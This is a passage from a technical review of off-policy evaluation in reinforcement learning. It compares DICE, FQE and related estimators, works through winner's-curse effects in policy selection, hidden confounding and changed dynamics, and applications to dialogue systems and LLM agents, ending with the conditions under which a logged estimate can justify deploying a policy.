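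**Coverage.** In the early tests, the behaviour policy was usually a noisier version of the target policy. Fu and colleagues report that all methods work better in this situation and suggest that its absence made the ratio estimators perform worse in DOPE. They did not test this explanation by changing only the relationship between the policies.

Their results suggest that poor coverage is not the whole explanation. BestDICE also ranked policies poorly on RL Unplugged, which they designed to have good coverage. D4RL provides several logs for the same target policies, and broader logs did not consistently help. When the random log replaced the expert log, BestDICE's error fell from 259 to 122 for Hopper but rose from 944 to 1,446 for HalfCheetah.

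The MetaWorld results support the same conclusion. DualDICE did poorly on these tasks even though the log contains plenty of the target policy's actions. The target policy makes up at least a fifth of the behaviour policy, so its probability of taking any action is at most 5 times the behaviour policy's. The two policies may still visit different states.

The larger tasks have more state variables and longer horizons, which makes the ratio harder to represent. But BestDICE also did poorly on the smallest task in RL Unplugged, in which a cart swings a pole upright. Its rank correlation there was −0.16, compared with 0.91 for the autoregressive model and about 0.7 for both versions of FQE. Task size alone therefore can't explain the gap, though no study here varied it separately.

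**Optimisation difficulty** is the explanation with the most direct experimental support. Successor-representation DICE kept DualDICE's objective but replaced the saddle-point problem with easier ones, and its errors were lower. In the calibration experiments, processing DualDICE's fitted ratios afterwards also reduced the error without adding data. That gain may have come from calibration or from taking a median, but either way it suggests that much of the error came from an unstable fit rather than from information missing from the log.

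Calibration made estimates worse when the effective sample size was low. A low effective sample size could be a sign of poor coverage, but van der Laan and Kallus calculated it from the fitted ratio, so it can also result from bad training.

Fu and colleagues add that FQE and learned models may benefit from years of work on network designs and optimisers for similar simulated tasks. That is plausible, but they did not test it either.

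In 2019, Nachum and colleagues chose DualDICE's learning rates separately for each control task, but later tests often kept the settings fixed. In the MetaWorld study, Biswas and colleagues used true values from five pilot runs to choose settings for Mixed-AC and FQE. They searched 2,520 combinations for Mixed-AC and 24 for FQE, while the paper lists a single configuration for each DICE method. This difference in tuning may have widened Mixed-AC's lead.

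There is weak evidence in DOPE that tuning is not enough. Fu and colleagues tuned VPM on the cart-and-pole task using the true values, then used the same settings on all the other tasks. Even on the cart-and-pole task, VPM's rank correlation was 0.01 and its error was about twice that of FQE with squared loss. This result covers only one ratio estimator on one task, and VPM is a different algorithm from DICE. None of these comparisons measured how much a DICE method would improve with extra tuning alone.

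New methods usually win in the papers that introduce them, as DualDICE did in 2019 and Mixed-AC did in 2026. BestDICE scored low in DOPE, but unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely reason, because Nachum and Yang, who developed several DICE methods, were among DOPE's authors. DOPE was not entirely neutral, since several of its authors had also worked on the autoregressive model that came first on RL Unplugged. Similarly, Le and Voloshin helped introduce FQE in the same year that their comparison recommended it. No study covered here gave the same estimators and logs to independent teams, so we don't know how much the results depend on who ran the test.

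The choice of metric may also explain part of the apparent decline. The early DICE papers reported errors for individual target policies, which can't show whether a method ranks policies correctly. In DOPE, BestDICE looked much weaker on ranking than on absolute error, a weakness the early tests could not have detected.

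## Can such an estimate decide whether a learned policy is deployed?

Most tests of these estimators measure their accuracy on target policies fixed in advance. Before deployment, however, a team usually trains many policies, estimates the value of each and gives most attention to the one with the highest estimate. This selection favours policies whose values have been overestimated.

### The highest of many estimates

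Suppose twenty policies all have a true value of 0.5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.08. (This was the standard error in the three-pair example when (B, stay) made up 1% of 1,000 transitions.) The highest of the twenty estimates is then about 0.65 on average, and with 100 policies it would be about 0.70. Each estimate is unbiased, but choosing the highest favours estimates with positive errors, an effect called the winner's curse. Estimates from the same log usually share some of their error, which reduces the overstatement. With twenty policies, it falls from 0.15 to about 0.075 if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75.

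An ordinary confidence bound doesn't solve the problem. For a single policy, a 95% lower bound is 1.645 standard errors, or 0.13, below the estimate. For the top-scoring policy, this bound averages 0.52, which is above the true value. A bound that holds for all twenty policies at once subtracts about 2.8 standard errors and averages 0.42 for the top-scoring policy. The team could also re-estimate the chosen policy's value on a fresh log, where the number of rejected candidates no longer matters.

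Training a policy on the log makes the overstatement worse, because the learning algorithm in effect searches a huge number of policies. Suppose there are 1,000 states that every policy visits equally often, with two actions in each. Every action's reward has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the log contains ten tries of each action in each state. The average logged reward of an action then has a standard error of 0.16. For a policy fixed in advance, these errors mostly cancel across states, so the estimate of its value has a standard error of 0.005. A learned policy that takes the action with the higher logged average in each state has an average error of +0.09 per state, which doesn't cancel. Its value estimated from the same log is 0.59, about eighteen standard errors above the true value of 0.5.

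Training on one part of the log and evaluating on another removes this bias, but not every form of the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example with a treatment dose between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in proportion to the dose, peaks near the top of the range and drops to zero at a dose of 1. If the peak is 1 and occurs at a dose of 0.99, a straight line through the origin fits uniformly spread data with a mean squared error of only 0.003. A policy that maximises the line's prediction chooses a dose of 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Evaluating that policy with a line fitted to separate data gives the same error, however large both samples are.

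Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. A published evaluation method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. Of 55 comparable papers they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their policies with a fitted model of outcomes.

FQE and learned simulators are fitted models in this sense. As a remedy, Bastani and colleagues prefer to reweight held-out outcomes by known action probabilities. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same safeguard, which withholds the test outcomes from the learning algorithm. A log of unknown origin lacks these probabilities. DICE also reweights real rewards, but its weights come from a fitted ratio that can have systematic errors. A team that picks policies by their DICE estimates will tend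 to pick those whose ratio errors raise the estimate, and a fresh log from the same source may repeat the errors.

### Ranking candidates and certifying a minimum

An error common to all candidate policies doesn't change their ranking, but it can invalidate the lower bound needed to certify that a policy is worth at least some minimum.

One team may rank policies to find the single best one, while another may want at least one good policy among five. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) argues that no single set of point estimates suits every purpose, and proposes estimating a distribution over each policy's value instead. For instance, a policy with a middling estimate and a wide distribution may be worth including in a list of five but not deploying directly.

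A shortlist also carries risk, because every policy on it will make real decisions during the live tests. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, score an estimator by the k policies it ranks highest:

SharpeRatio@k = (best true value on the shortlist − value of the behaviour policy) / standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist.

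They tested five estimators on seven simulated tasks. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, weighting rewards by ratios from BestDICE gave the lowest value error and regret. But for shortlists of more than three policies, this estimator was among the worst choices, because it sent poor policies to the live test. Across all tasks and random seeds, the best estimator by the new score differed from the best by the usual value error in 42 of 70 trials.

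The score is flawed because the standard deviation also penalises unusually good policies. If the behaviour policy is worth 0.4, a shortlist with values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 4.2, while one with values 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 scores only 2.7, although each of its policies is at least as good as its counterpart in the first. A team worried about harm would do better to look at the worst policy on the shortlist.

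### Adding a few live trials

Evaluators can also combine logged data with live trials. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the off-policy estimate of each policy's value as one noisy observation and each live episode as another. Suppose a policy's estimate is 0.65 with an error of 0.08, and ten live episodes average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per episode. Weighting each source by its precision gives a combined estimate of about 0.59.

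The method also shares information between policies. It measures how differently two policies act in the logged states and assumes that policies that act alike have similar values. After each trial, a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unknown values and their uncertainty, updates the value estimates for all the candidates. The next trial tests the policy whose predicted value plus an uncertainty bonus is highest.

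Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on nine control tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks, and three Atari games, with 50 or 200 candidates at a time. Starting from FQE estimates, the method cut regret on the robot-arm tasks by more than half within 100 episodes. Dividing the same number of episodes evenly among the candidates, without using logged data, did worse than using the FQE estimates alone. On a real robot that stacks objects, FQE already ranked the policies well, and fewer than 200 live trials led to a better choice.

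Fifty episodes of live trials on the control tasks improved on every set of starting estimates, including the BestDICE estimates from DOPE. However, starting with no estimates could give better results than starting with ones as poor as those from DICE or importance sampling.

Live trials have to be safe enough to run. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that a controller in the hardware stops a dangerous policy before it does damage, but a hospital has no equivalent. Policies may also keep learning once they run, and nobody can tell beforehand which candidates will improve. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets* (2026) therefore uses the live interaction budget for training as well as testing.

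### Ratios left over from policy learning

Some algorithms that learn a policy from a log also produce a ratio for each logged pair. Reusing these ratios to evaluate the policy would save work, but they are not always occupancy ratios.

AlgaeDICE looks for the policy with the highest ρ(π) − α · D_f(d^π‖d^D), where α sets the penalty for straying from the data. It solves a DualDICE-like problem for the current policy while improving it. OptiDICE, a method from 2021, leaves out the separate policy and optimises the occupancy itself:

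maximise Σ d(s, a)R(s, a) − α · D_f(d‖d^D)
subject to the conservation rule at every state.

Its rule covers states instead of state-action pairs, so the actions can vary. In the three-pair example, with f(x) = x²/2 and α = 0.2, the solution has occupancies of 0.4 for "go", 0.2 for "wait" and 0.4 for "stay". The corresponding policy chooses "go" two thirds of the time in A and has a value of 0.46. Dividing the occupancies by the data shares gives true occupancy ratios of 1, 0.5 and 2.

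OptiDICE has trailed other methods on large continuous tasks, and later variants improved on it with semi-gradient updates. In OptiDICE, the function ν(s) enforces the conservation rule, and the term for flow into a state comes from the gradient of ν at the next state. A semi-gradient update treats the next state's value as a fixed number, as FQE does. This makes training more stable but removes the flow term.

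*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* works out what remains. In a simplified version called SemiDICE, which also replaces the starting states with states from the log, the learned weights w satisfy

Σ π_D(a|s) · w(s, a) = 1 in every state, with the sum over actions,

where π_D(a|s) is the share of logged visits to s in which action a was taken. This makes w the ratio π(a|s)/π_D(a|s). It corrects how often the policy takes each action in a state, but not how often it reaches the state. The table applies both kinds of ratio to the policy that chooses "go" two thirds of the time:

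| Pair | Reward | Data share | Occupancy ratio | Policy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, go) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| (A, wait) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (B, stay) | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated value | | | 0.46 | 0.28 |

The policy ratios cannot be used to evaluate the learned policy, but they may still produce a good one, since imitating the log with these ratios as weights only requires them to be in the right proportions within each state.

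CORSDICE, the method proposed in the same paper, recovers the missing part. It keeps the policy ratios fixed and solves a second DICE problem for one ratio per state, d^π(s)/d^D(s). In the example these ratios are 0.75 for A and 2 for B, and multiplying them by the policy ratios gives back 1, 0.5 and 2. The second problem contains an average inside a convex function, which CORSDICE estimates by regression instead of training a critic. Root-mean-square errors in the estimated returns of SemiDICE policies were:

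| Weights | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE's own | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| After the recovery step | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

CORSDICE uses the recovered ratios to keep costs, such as collisions, below a limit. The algorithm raises the penalty on cost while the estimated cost exceeds the limit, so a wrong estimate can lead directly to an unsafe policy. On a benchmark of 38 tasks with such limits, CORSDICE was the only method in the main comparison that kept its average cost within the limit on every task.

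Even a recovered ratio is not enough for a final evaluation. It describes the policy implied by the weights, but the team deploys a network trained to imitate that policy, and the network may act differently. The ratio also comes from the log used to train the policy, so the winner's curse applies. Fitting a new ratio for the deployed network on held-out data avoids both problems.

### What a log of unknown origin can hide

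All the methods so far assume that the recorded state is complete and that the environment will behave the same way after deployment. These assumptions are hard to check without knowing how the log was collected.

**Hidden causes of past actions** can reverse a conclusion. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors can see this, but the record doesn't show it, so all patients look the same in the log. The drug helps both groups equally:

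| | Mildly ill | Severely ill |
|---|---|---|
| Share given the drug | 10% | 90% |
| Recovery with the drug | 90% | 40% |
| Recovery without the drug | 80% | 30% |

If everyone were treated, 65% of patients would recover, compared with 55% if nobody were. But in the log, 45% of treated patients recovered, compared with 75% of untreated ones, because most treated patients were severely ill. Half of the patients received the drug, so the ratio for the policy "always treat" is 2 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The estimated value is therefore 0.45 for "always treat" and 0.75 for "never treat".

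The diagnostics don't reveal the error. The ratio averages 1, the effective sample size is half the log, and every balance check passes. More data would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. The evaluator would need the probability of treatment given the severity, not just the fact that doctors treated 50% of patients. The problem wouldn't arise if treatment had been random, but an evaluator who doesn't know where the log came from can't assume that it was.

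**An incomplete state** can make the estimate wrong even if past decisions didn't depend on the missing information. Suppose a drug works only the first time a patient takes it, and the record doesn't count doses. If most logged patients took it once, the log will show good results for the drug, and the estimate for a policy that prescribes it every day will be too high. Adding each patient's history to the state would fix this, but the estimate would then suffer from the curse of horizon.

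**Changed dynamics** make an accurate estimate out of date. In the three-pair example, suppose that after an update "go" reaches B only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in A. The target policy's value falls from 0.5 to 0.33, but the estimate from the old log is still 0.5. A log with equal numbers of "go" transitions from before and after the update gives an estimate of 0.43, which is wrong for both periods. Dates would let the evaluator compare the two periods, but a set of unlabelled transitions may not include them.

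**Wrong starting states** are easier to overlook because they enter the calculation separately. If the evaluator has no sample of starting states and uses the logged states instead, a fifth of the episodes in the example appear to start in B, where the policy is worth 1, and the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. This error matters less when γ is close to 1 and the starting state soon stops affecting which states the policy visits.

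### Dialogue systems

The most direct test of DICE against human judgement is ENIGMA, which Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*. It estimates how people would rate a dialogue system, using only their conversations with other systems, and doesn't need those systems' action probabilities.

People rate a conversation once, at the end, and conversations vary in length. ENIGMA pads them with dummy turns to a common length and links the end of each to the start of another. The linked conversations form a process that never ends, so the average-reward form of DICE applies. The networks for ζ and ν start from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and ENIGMA normalises the final estimate by the sum of the ratios.

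In the first test, 20 people each held five conversations with each of 24 systems that sell flight tickets. ENIGMA evaluated each system from the logs of the other 23. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.96 with the human scores, compared with 0.73 for self-play, which simulates the customer with a learned model. Among the better systems, the correlations were 0.89 for ENIGMA and 0.37 for self-play. In a second test, with 29 systems built for casual conversation, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.59.

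These results depended on logs from similar systems. Jiang and colleagues collected such logs on purpose, because conversations between humans differ too much from those of an imperfect machine. In the second test, ENIGMA's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when they excluded logs from systems similar to the target. This drop fits the theory, because the state is the whole conversation so far. The exact ratio therefore again resembles a product of action probabilities, and only the network's ability to generalise between similar conversations keeps the problem manageable. The correlations also don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low overall.

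### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on evaluating language models from logs mostly uses other estimators. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model of the environment and let the new agent act inside it. Their method, ADWM, does not need the logging agent's probabilities, but it needs access to the new agent's internals because it uses gradients of that agent's probabilities. They tested it on tasks including web shopping and multi-step question answering.

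Over six comparisons, ADWM's estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with the true order of the policies. FQE averaged 0.10 and plain importance sampling −0.61, even though Liu and colleagues gave the importance-sampling methods the logging probabilities. The trajectory weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, which differed in how randomly they acted, so these results don't establish that ADWM can distinguish agents of similar quality. None of the comparisons included a DICE method.

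OTROPE (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) handles single answers and needs no action probabilities from either model. Other language models first grade the new model's answers. OTROPE then corrects these grades using the graders' errors on older answers that people have labelled, giving more weight to older answers whose meaning is close to the new ones. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, its average error in estimating GPT-4's win rate was 0.049, compared with 0.086 for the same kind of correction without weights. Xiang and colleagues assume that old and new prompts have the same distribution, which is the starting-state assumption in another form.

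Two applied papers make only modest claims for their estimates. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) needs action probabilities, which it estimates by fitting classifiers to the logs of 23 sessions. It evaluates each turn separately and doesn't claim an unbiased value for whole conversations. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) uses FQE, which needs no action probabilities, to rank policies on logs kept out of training, then tests the top few live.

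### When an estimate can inform the decision

Choosing which policies get a live trial is the less demanding use. The estimates have to rank good candidates above bad ones, and a team can test this on earlier policies whose live performance it knows. The trial also has to be small enough, or closely enough supervised, that a bad candidate does little harm.

Deploying a policy without a trial requires a lower bound on its value that exceeds the minimum the team would accept, often the performance of the current system. The bound is meaningful only under these conditions:

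- Someone knows enough about the log's history to say that the record includes whatever influenced both past actions and their outcomes. Behaviour-agnostic methods remove the need for action probabilities, but not for this knowledge.
- The environment and the starting states will be the same after deployment as in the data.
- The log covers what the policy does. If it doesn't, the bound must assume the worst about the missing part, as the range from coverage-stopped FORE does.
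- The team has fixed the policy and the estimator's settings before looking at the evaluation data, or the bound allows for every combination it tried.
- The bound allows for errors in the fitted functions and in training as well as for the limited size of the log.

Neither CoinDICE nor the minimax value interval fully meets the last condition. For now, a DICE estimate from a log of unknown origin can justify a supervised trial, or a decision not to run one, but not an unsupervised deployment where failure would have serious consequences.
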